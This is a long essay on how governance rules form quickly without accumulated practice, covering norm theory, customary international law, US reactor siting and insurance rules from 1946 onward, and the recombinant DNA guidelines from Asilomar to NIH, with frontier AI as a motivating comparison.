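# Can Institutions Form Governance Norms Fast Enough Without Decades of Accumulated Practice?

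## How governance norms form, and how to tell a durable rule from a brittle one

Governance norms are shared expectations about how people should carry out an activity and how others should check their work. Some appear in statutes, but many do not. Surgical teams count their sponges before they close a wound, and airline crews read checklists aloud. In an old field, such habits rest on accumulated practice, meaning the past cases, accident investigations, inspections and trained people from which regulators learn how a rule works.

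People sometimes have to write working rules within months or a few years, before practice exists, a process called compressed norm formation. An official in the late 1940s who had to decide how far from a town a nuclear reactor could stand had no accident reports to read, because nobody had yet seen a large reactor fail. The official also had no inspectors with twenty years on the job, and the builders wanted an answer that year. Biologists who learned to splice genes in the 1970s faced a similar problem, as did American legislators with the early internet, financial regulators with cryptocurrency, and, since 2023, lawmakers with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the resulting rules have lasted for decades, and others fell almost at once.

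### Where accumulated practice comes from

Institutions accumulate practice in several ways. A court settles a dispute and publishes its reasons, and later courts follow those reasons or explain why a new case differs. After enough disputes, a lawyer can tell a client roughly what the law allows. Accident investigators find the part or decision that failed and recommend a change to every similar machine. Inspectors visit sites where nothing has gone wrong and learn what normal looks like. Professional schools then pass on the results. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) observes that training teaches priorities as well as technique, so that doctors learn to put life above all else and soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain goals.

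Severe accidents in systems like civil aviation are so rare that most people who work in them never see one, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on why societies manage some technologies better than others. Airlines and regulators therefore do much of their learning by tracking the many faults that kill nobody. Because aircraft are standardised and operators are technically competent, a lesson from one company can reach the rest.

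Drug regulation shows how long governance norms can take to form. The United States Congress banned adulterated and misbranded medicines in 1906. It did not require manufacturers to show the government that a new drug was safe until 1938, the year after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people. It did not require them to show that a drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the country. It therefore took fifty-six years for the law to require that medicines be both safe and effective, and the two disasters were a major reason Congress added those requirements.

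A regulator that must act quickly can borrow rules, tests or expertise from an older field. How well they work depends on how closely the new activity resembles the old one.

### Norms, rules, standards, promises and laws

People use "norm", "rule", "standard", "law" and "voluntary commitment" loosely, but the differences matter when asking how fast each can appear. A norm is an expectation about how people should behave. A rule is a norm put into definite words that somebody applies; a hospital's written procedure for counting sponges is a rule although no legislature passed it. A standard is a technical specification, usually from an engineering or professional body, for how to build, measure or test something. (Lawyers also use the word for a loose legal test such as "reasonable care".) Laws are rules that courts and agencies can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company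 or profession that no court or agency can enforce as such. It may still carry weight, because people who break a norm attract disapproval. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this quality of "oughtness" as what separates norms from other kinds of rules.

Whoever drafts a rule must also decide what to measure. Danger can't be measured directly, so most rules rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the drafters care about, such as speed for the risk of a crash or reactor power for the harm a reactor could do. Inspectors can check a proxy, but the rule assumes that it will keep rising and falling with the danger. Drafters can guard against a bad assumption with built-in revision, a procedure or deadline in the rule for changing it. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, a treaty about the seabed off a country's coast, let any member ask for revision once the treaty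 had been in force for five years.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that governments can steer a technology easily when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say which way to steer it. By the time the harms are plain, people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The Domain Name System, the internet's address book, may be an example. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), suggests that a different early design might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments.

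Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the remedies. Most of these concern the ability to change course: keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected, choosing designs that tolerate error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Built-in revision applies the same idea to the text of a rule.

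The record since 1980 is also better than the starkest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the success to new technologies with familiar dangers, such as a novel factory that emits chemicals regulators already understand. Other successes come from systems such as aviation, where engineers build in layers of backup, and from cases where the risk lies in the research itself and not in products already on sale. The hard cases involve unfamiliar causes of harm, harms that depend on how people respond, and capabilities too diffuse to define well, a description that fits general-purpose AI. The article is optimistic, but it acknowledges that letting harm occur and then catching up counts as success only where the damage is slow and reversible.

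The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Passing laws faster would close this gap but would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what the laws should contain. An essay in The Bridge (2018), written by an advocate of light regulation who partly welcomes the gap, cites Larry Downes's claim that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. As one example, the essay says competition from the Firefox and Chrome browsers made the American government's attempt to break up Microsoft moot, but the government settled in 2001, before either browser existed. Officials do feel the problem, though. Michael Huerta, head of the Federal Aviation Administration, said in 2016 that innovation moves at the speed of imagination and government at the speed of government.

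The essay recommends "soft law", which includes industry best practices, technical standards and agency guidance. Critics call soft law too lax or too informal, but the essay argues that the pace of change makes both complaints increasingly irrelevant. That pace does explain why agencies turn to guidance instead of statutes, but it isn't evidence that companies follow the guidance.

### How a norm spreads

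Finnemore and Sikkink, drawing on international politics, describe a life cycle of norms with three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard of behaviour. If enough sign on, the norm passes a tipping point and cascades, as other governments adopt it for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. In the last stage people take the norm for granted, which is why few now debate whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war.

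A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, and the time this takes varies widely. The Seneca Falls women's rights convention met in 1848, but only by 1930 had twenty states granted women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had joined the Ottawa treaty by December. The political scientist Margarita Petrova finds that campaigners and leading states deliberately brought about rapid adoption of both this treaty and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. She argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm spread.

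Norms seem to form faster if they are clear and specific, if they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, or if they build on an older norm. The taboo on chemical weapons, for example, gained strength from an existing prohibition on poison and the practice behind it. Practice can also come after the rule, as it did with the protection of wounded soldiers. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, and governments signed the first Geneva Convention five years later. The Red Cross then spent decades teaching the rules to soldiers and recording violations.

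The norm life cycle describes how norms spread better than it predicts when they will. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip or when to expect it. Norms can also lose support after a cascade. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the land-mine treaty.

### Does a norm need time?

International lawyers have argued over how long a norm takes to form, because one source of their law is custom, which is what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The leading ruling came from the International Court of Justice (1969) in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by the equidistance method, which draws a boundary at equal distance from the nearest points of each coast. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 convention containing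 this method, so its neighbours argued that it had become custom and applied to everyone.

The convention had been in force for less than five years. The Court held that a short period did not in itself prevent a new customary rule from forming, but that practice in that period, including the practice of the states most affected, had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and show a general recognition of legal obligation. The equidistance method failed that test. The neighbours could cite some fifteen boundaries, but over half of the states concerned were members of the convention or soon would be, and so were presumably just applying it. The Court found no evidence that the others thought the law required them to use the method. States may act very regularly out of courtesy or convenience alone, as they do in diplomatic ceremony.

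The United Nations General Assembly passed resolutions on outer space in 1961 and 1963, when states had little practice there. In 1965 Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, argued that customary international law could form without such practice. As Mejía-Lemos (2015) reconstructs the argument in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, Cheng held that custom consists only of a shared belief that a rule is binding. Because a belief can form at once, so can custom, and a resolution with no legal force of its own can serve as evidence of it. Cheng did not think the space resolutions had passed this test, but he thought the ban on claiming celestial bodies might become custom in time if states, including both superpowers, upheld it.

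Most of the objections concern the missing practice. Mejía-Lemos concludes that the way custom works does not support Cheng's claim that belief is enough. The jurist Robert Jennings called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms". The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, a 2018 text by a United Nations body of legal experts, like the Court, requires no particular duration, but it states that a general practice takes some time to emerge and that instant custom does not exist. According to the Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, a summary of the project, the General Assembly took note of the text in December 2018, after governments had commented on a draft.

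Cheng's critics have the stronger argument, and their reasoning can be applied, with some care, to domestic regulation. Time matters mainly because it allows cases to accumulate. Regulators could build up practice quickly for an activity that produces thousands of observable trials a month, but they may learn little in twenty years about one whose failures come once in a generation. The analogy does not extend to effectiveness, because a custom exists once states follow it and feel obliged to, whether or not it does any good, while a safety rule has to do some good.

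### Four yardsticks

A durable rule stays in force, people obey it, and it still addresses the problem it was written to solve, with amendments where needed. A brittle rule is one that courts strike down, that people evade or abandon, or that stays in force after it no longer fits the problem. These definitions give four measures of durability: survival, revision, compliance and fit.

Survival is the easiest to check, since repeals and court rulings have dates. Revision means change through the rule's own procedure, not through court defeat or neglect. A rule can survive even when it is hard to revise. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which opened for signature when only three countries had launched a satellite, is still in force. Yet Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, judges that national rivalries have made it politically unrealistic to amend existing space agreements or negotiate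 new ones, and that custom has not produced a coherent set of binding norms in their place.

Compliance is harder to observe because people who break rules tend to hide it, and a breach does not always mean the norm has lost its force. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that when the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against them, since without one the country would have had no need to justify their use.

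Fit, the match between a rule and the risk it addresses, takes the most judgement to assess, and it is why a rule's survival alone proves little. For about two decades the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of those above a certain strength. It used strength as a proxy for the real concern, which was that American intelligence could not read some foreign communications. Vermeer finds that the controls probably did slow the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users got hold of it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost business abroad. Weak "export-grade" codes also entered technical standards and contributed to flaws that came to light in 2023 in a radio system for public safety agencies. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls, but much of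 the harm here came from following them, so a rule can have good compliance and still fit the risk poorly.

Rules also survive for reasons unrelated to merit. Repealing them takes effort, and some people benefit from keeping them. Slavery rested on norms that whole societies took for granted. A rule against a rare disaster may last untested simply because the disaster has not yet happened.

### The limits of famous cases

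Atomic energy, recombinant DNA, the early internet and cryptocurrency are mostly American cases, and people study them because they are famous. Vermeer acknowledges that the RAND study similarly chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering primarily because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. It found none of them a perfect match. Choosing cases this way leaves out hurried rules that failed in obscurity and those that worked too smoothly to interest historians. Research on norms has the same weakness, since successful campaigns attract more study. Finnemore and Sikkink do mention one useful failure, the temperance movement, which many women's suffrage campaigners also organised but which never reached a tipping point.

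Hindsight also distorts judgments of past rules. A historian who knows that a feared accident never happened may call the original caution excessive, even though the caution may have prevented the accident. One clear counterexample can still refute a sweeping claim, such as that nobody can write a lasting rule without decades of experience, but we can't estimate from a handful of cases how likely the next hurried rule is to last.

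## Atomic energy: safety rules for reactors with almost no operating record

In the spring of 1946 the American government owned almost every nuclear reactor in the world, having built them for its wartime bomb programme. The oldest had started up less than four years before. Congress still created a complete legal regime for atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, through the Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

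### A government monopoly

The Act made the government sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the plants that made or used it. It created a class of secret, "restricted data", which American law still recognises. Everyone who worked for the new Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors had to pass a security investigation. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history they wrote for the agency that now licenses American reactors, describe the fight in Congress as largely over whether civilians or soldiers would run the Commission. The civilians won, although the military kept its own channel to the president.

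Two things explain the speed. The War Department had started planning in 1944, so Congress had earlier work to draw on. The law also applied to few people, because only the government and its contractors had reactors. The Commission's main duty was to make weapons, but the Act also encouraged it to develop peaceful uses. It therefore owned the reactors, promoted the technology and judged its safety.

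### Trials on paper

In June 1947 the Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Engineers had made cars and aircraft safer by trial and error, but Teller thought this method intolerable for reactors and wrote that the trials "had to be on paper". A mistake in a car might kill ten people and one in an aircraft 150, while a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

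The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and to show that the safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible accident the designer had missed, they sent the analysis back as inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience, not theory, and he resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. He had a point, but there was no experience to use. In the mid-1950s, McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that reactors had caused almost no serious accidents, so there were still none of the statistics that insurers and engineers usually use to work out an acceptable risk.

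Some practice could come from older fields. For the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core, engineers started from the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Even so, the society took from 1955 to 1963 to add a section on nuclear vessels. Limits on radiation exposure came from X-ray and radium work, where professional bodies had been setting doses since 1934. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the Commission used those bodies' limits in its own plants, wrote them into rules that took effect in 1957, and tightened those rules from January 1961, after the professional bodies had lowered their recommended doses. Outside bodies kept revising both the vessel code and the exposure limits, but nobody had comparable knowledge about where to put a reactor.

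### The square-root rule

By 1948 the Safeguard Committee had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that its operator must control:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, about three times the electricity a power station gets from it. The committee used it as a proxy for the amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments that build up as uranium atoms split, much as lawmakers now use training compute as a proxy for the danger of an AI model. It imagined an accident in a reactor with no containment building, in which half of the fission products escaped and drifted away in a cloud. After allowing for weather and evacuation, it set the boundary where a person would receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which can kill. The distance to that boundary grows with the square root of thermal power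 if the dose rises in proportion to power and falls with the square of distance.

For a small early reactor of 10 megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts, the square root of the power is 100 and the radius is one mile. A modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is about 1,732, which gives a radius of 17.3 miles.

Under this formula, the land required rises in direct proportion to power, at roughly 0.31 square miles per megawatt. The small reactor needs about three square miles and the large one about 940, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island. Larger plants usually cost less per megawatt, but they would need just as much land per megawatt.

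This mattered little while the government was the only builder, because it could put its biggest reactors in sparsely populated parts of Washington state, South Carolina and Idaho.

### Private owners

The government monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 American leaders feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to produce useful nuclear power, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. A new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the technical information that the 1946 Act had kept secret. It required the Commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while the Commission continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock judge that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency.

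Members of Congress considered creating a separate regulator but decided against it, mainly because the country had so few reactor specialists that two agencies would have competed for them. The Commission's hazards staff consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries when it joined the new licensing division in 1955. A year later it had fourteen professionals. The double mandate thus resulted partly from the field's inexperience, which left too few trained people to staff an independent regulator.

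The licensing rules also allowed for gaps in knowledge. A company could get a construction permit before it had settled every safety question, as long as it offered "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It then needed a second licence to load fuel. This gave the Commission time to learn, but the company would have spent heavily on the plant before the final decision.

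### From distance to containment

Electricity companies wanted reactors near their customers because transmission lines cost money. General Electric's designers had already shown one way to do this at West Milton, New York, where they enclosed a submarine reactor in a large steel shell twenty-five to thirty miles from Albany and its neighbours. Nearly all later American power reactors had containment buildings. The square-root rule was based on an accident at a reactor without containment, so the Commission's staff gradually stopped relying on it and judged each site separately.

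That approach became awkward in 1958, with a small reactor planned for Elk River, Minnesota. The company calculated that in a severe accident, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) to the thyroid. The staff and the safeguards committee thought this figure was much too high to accept as a standard, but they approved the site after asking for tight containment and more land. The commissioners then asked how the decision compared with earlier ones.

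In 1959 the Commission published a draft list of siting factors, with an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile for any reactor and up to three-quarters of a mile for large ones. The draft also called for large reactors to be ten to twenty miles from big cities. Industry disliked it. An executive of Commonwealth Edison, which was building the Dresden plant in Illinois, asked whether Dresden counted as large. He said it did that year but would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. The Commission withdrew the draft.

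Pressure for a written rule came back in 1960, after the staff informally turned down a site at Jamestown, New York. City officials complained that the requirements had not existed when they first discussed the project. Clifford Beck, who led the hazards staff, then worked out a method that went roughly as follows:

1. Assume the "maximum credible accident", in which a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the fuel melts.
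2. Assume that all the noble gases, half of the halogens (including iodine) and one percent of the solids reach the containment building. Together these make up nearly 16 percent of the fission products.
3. Assume that the building holds, and leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day.
4. Draw the exclusion boundary where a person would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours.

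A low-population zone surrounded this area, where the same dose limits applied to exposure over the whole accident. The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than the zone's outer edge.

Under these assumptions, only about 0.016 percent of the fission products would leak on the first day, about three thousand times less than the square-root rule allowed for. Beck could therefore set a much stricter dose limit and still get far shorter distances. The calculation still included thermal power, but the result now depended mostly on the building.

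The safeguards committee worried that numbers nobody could prove by experiment would become binding rules. The worry was reasonable, because the Commission's director of biology and medicine admitted that there was no generally accepted emergency limit for the thyroid and that the 300-rem figure was arbitrary. Beck agreed that it was arbitrary but thought a published starting point was better than private judgment. They compromised by calling the criteria guides. The Commission approved them in March 1962 as an interim measure.

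The table uses Mazuzan and Walker's figures for three early plants. The square-root distances come from applying the older formula to the same thermal power.

| Reactor | Thermal power (megawatts) | Square-root rule (miles) | 1962 criteria (miles) | Actual exclusion distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
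| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Indian Point fell short of the criteria, but the staff accepted its double containment as compensation. The match elsewhere was close, but Beck's staff meant the criteria to reflect decisions the Commission had already made. The agreement is therefore evidence that the officials were consistent, but it can't show that they were right about the risk.

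The 1962 rule soon ran into a problem as reactors grew. Utilities ordered twenty reactors in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. Larger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match. In October 1967 a Commission task force reported that if the emergency cooling failed, a melting core could break through containment. The Commission could no longer assume that the building would hold in every case, so it had to rely on cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

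Even so, the 1962 interim criteria remained in use after the agency that wrote them was abolished. In 1996 regulators revised the approach for new plants and moved the dose calculation to another part of the regulations, but they kept a limit of 25 rem over two hours.

### The Detroit reactor and Price-Anderson

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked for a permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. This type was far less familiar than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. Two months before, a power surge had damaged the core of the Commission's experimental breeder in Idaho. The safeguards committee concluded that it did not have enough information to be assured that the plant could run at that site without danger to the public.

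The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the Commission had not yet decided on the permit. The Commission refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report. On 2 August 1956 it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

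Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was furious. He proposed making the safeguards committee a statutory body, publishing its reports on licence applications and requiring a public hearing on each application. The Commission disliked all three ideas, so Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

Private insurers would cover no more than $60 million of damage per reactor, and a General Electric manager warned that his company would stop work on the Dresden reactor without government help. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover. Anderson chose that sum more or less arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage from a reactor accident. A government study the same year put property damage in the worst case it considered at $7 billion.

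Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, by which time insurers would have a record to work from. Instead it has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to the end of 2065. Since a 1975 amendment, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than private insurance covers, and the government's share has been eliminated. The total available is now roughly $16 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, too little to require the owners' contributions. Critics call the Act's limit on liability a subsidy, and Walker and Wellock agree that its motive was largely promotional, though it also protected accident victims. Judged by survival and revision, it is one of the most durable rules in this history, but how well it fits the risk remains unknown because no accident has been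 large enough to show that.

### Careful or captured?

The argument that early caution worked rests partly on where the bad accidents happened. The breeder core that failed in 1955 and the small army reactor that killed three operators in 1961 were both in the Idaho desert. Had the Commission put its experiments near towns, the same mistakes could have done much more harm. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactivity. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. Because it was used to imagining accidents in advance, the safeguards committee also pressed the problem of core melting in 1966, well before a commercial plant had a major meltdown.

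The clean record from the early years is weak evidence of safety. Only six sizeable power reactors had begun operating by 1962, too few to show whether serious accidents were rare or had not yet had time to happen. The Commission did not recruit Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the probability of a major accident until 1972, according to Nuclear News (2021). By then he could draw on more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data.

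The evidence that the industry captured its regulator is mixed. The Detroit permit and Commissioner Willard Libby's fear that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" support the claim. So do the 1962 siting criteria, because the staff copied whole sections word for word from a redraft by the industry's trade association. But the industry's text mostly changed the emphasis and left Beck's numbers in place, and in the 1960s the Commission also had an informal ban on reactors inside cities. Many utilities were hesitant about the programme in the 1950s, and the Commission and Congress pushed them.

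The Commission's conduct in 1970 and 1971 is harder to defend. In small-scale tests in Idaho, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, against twelve feet in a power reactor, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. The Commission tried to keep the tests from the public and did not tell its oversight committee in Congress. It had already diverted money from research on the safety of existing reactors to the breeder programme. The public had the same reason to distrust the Commission as to distrust a captured regulator, though "capture" is perhaps the wrong word for an agency whose own mission included promoting the technology.

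Congress abolished the Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The Commission's mandate to do both, as set out in 1954, had lasted twenty years.

The balance between speed and caution is shifting again. An executive order of May 2025 gave the agency eighteen months to revise its regulations comprehensively and set an eighteen-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In March 2026 the agency finished a licensing framework for reactors of any type, Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and in July it proposed a further 553-page overhaul. Two other changes that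 year loosen the requirements Anderson won in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) relaxes the rules for conducting licensing hearings. The other change, announced in November, limits the safeguards committee's reviews to novel designs and significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

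## Recombinant DNA: from a scientists' letter to federal guidelines, 1973 to 2026

The biologists who first spliced genes raised concerns about their technique before most people had heard of it. In 1973 participants in a scientific conference sent a letter expressing concern, and three years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed federal guidelines. NIH has amended them many times since. In August 2026 it proposed to replace them, but they were apparently still in force at the start of December.

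### The technique and the fear

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A scientist takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with a restriction enzyme (a protein that cuts DNA at particular points) and mixes it with pieces of DNA from another species, such as a frog. Some of these pieces fill the gap and close the loop. The scientist then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA every time it divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign DNA makes up less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's DNA.

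Researchers usually worked with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Their strain, K-12, came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. If bacteria carrying a toxin gene escaped, they might settle in people's intestines or pass the gene to the bacteria already there. Many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug.

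In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and on 28 June a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus's genes into a bacterium that grows in the gut. Mertz had doubts too. She said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", as quoted in Distillations magazine. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

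Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because the virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine given to several million people. About a hundred scientists reviewed the subject in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates, and no proof that any known virus caused human cancer. The published proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA.

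### A letter and a pause

By then the technique had become much easier. In 1972 researchers found that one restriction enzyme left "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces of DNA it had cut would readily join. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford soon used it to combine two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

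Two of the participants asked the organisers to discuss the dangers. The meeting had half a day left and gave the subject about half an hour. Those still present voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the letter, which the journal *Science* printed in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the work, and in April 1974 he and six other scientists met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

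In its report, published that July, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacterial strains antibiotic resistance or toxins they lacked. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

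The pause was voluntary. Within a month Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments already under way. The British plasmid specialist Ephraim Anderson was unhappy, partly because *Nature* had left a word out of the report, which made it appear to ban research he had done for years. In October 1974, NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

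### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came back to Asilomar on 24 February 1975, about ninety from the United States and the rest from a dozen other countries. Berg had chosen the guests. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

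Working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids, viruses and animal DNA. The plasmid group classified experiments at length by supposed danger. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The virus group had misunderstood its schedule and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened. The draft was two pages long, and one page was a dissent by Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who wanted researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA.

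The virus group could borrow from an older field, because the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, already had safety rules for work with tumour viruses. The group recommended treating most recombinant experiments like work with moderate-risk viruses. The institute's rules came from laboratories where infection was a danger. NIH had dedicated one group of laboratories to the memory of scientists who died of diseases they caught during their research.

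The other important idea at the meeting was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a Medical Research Council biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted energetically. Because buildings leak and people make mistakes, Brenner wanted researchers to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of specialists stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper.

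On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might treat a scientist whose experiment hurt someone. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' research. According to Fredrickson, the scientists became more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and handed out copies the next morning, with the session due to end at noon.

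Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and most people voted in favour. They then argued over the details. One person shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" a working group's text. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole document as a provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped write the call for a pause, and Cohen, who refused to support unsettled wording.

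The advisory committee first met the next day, 28 February, and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH could move this fast because it had set up the committee four months earlier and already controlled the researchers' funding.

### Rules for hazards nobody had measured

Over the next ten months the advisory committee produced three versions of permanent guidelines. It settled on a text in December 1975 by voting on how dangerous each kind of experiment might be. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson later called this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The committee did not expect a public hearing, but Fredrickson held one in February 1976. NIH issued the final text on 23 June.

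The guidelines combined two scales. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4:

- P1 was the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory.
- P4 required airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through fitted gloves.

Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 required the K-12 strain of *E. coli* with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to disable the bacterium further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile. They also had to give NIH data on its survival. EK2 required that no more than about one bacterium in a hundred million be able to carry the foreign DNA out of the laboratory under test conditions.

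Each kind of experiment required a particular combination of laboratory and bacterium. A scientist who cloned random pieces of monkey or human DNA needed either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 bacterium or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 one. A weaker bacterium could therefore make up for a less secure building, much as a reactor's containment building could make up for a shorter distance to the nearest town. Cloning random pieces of DNA from other mammals required only P3 and EK2. NIH banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

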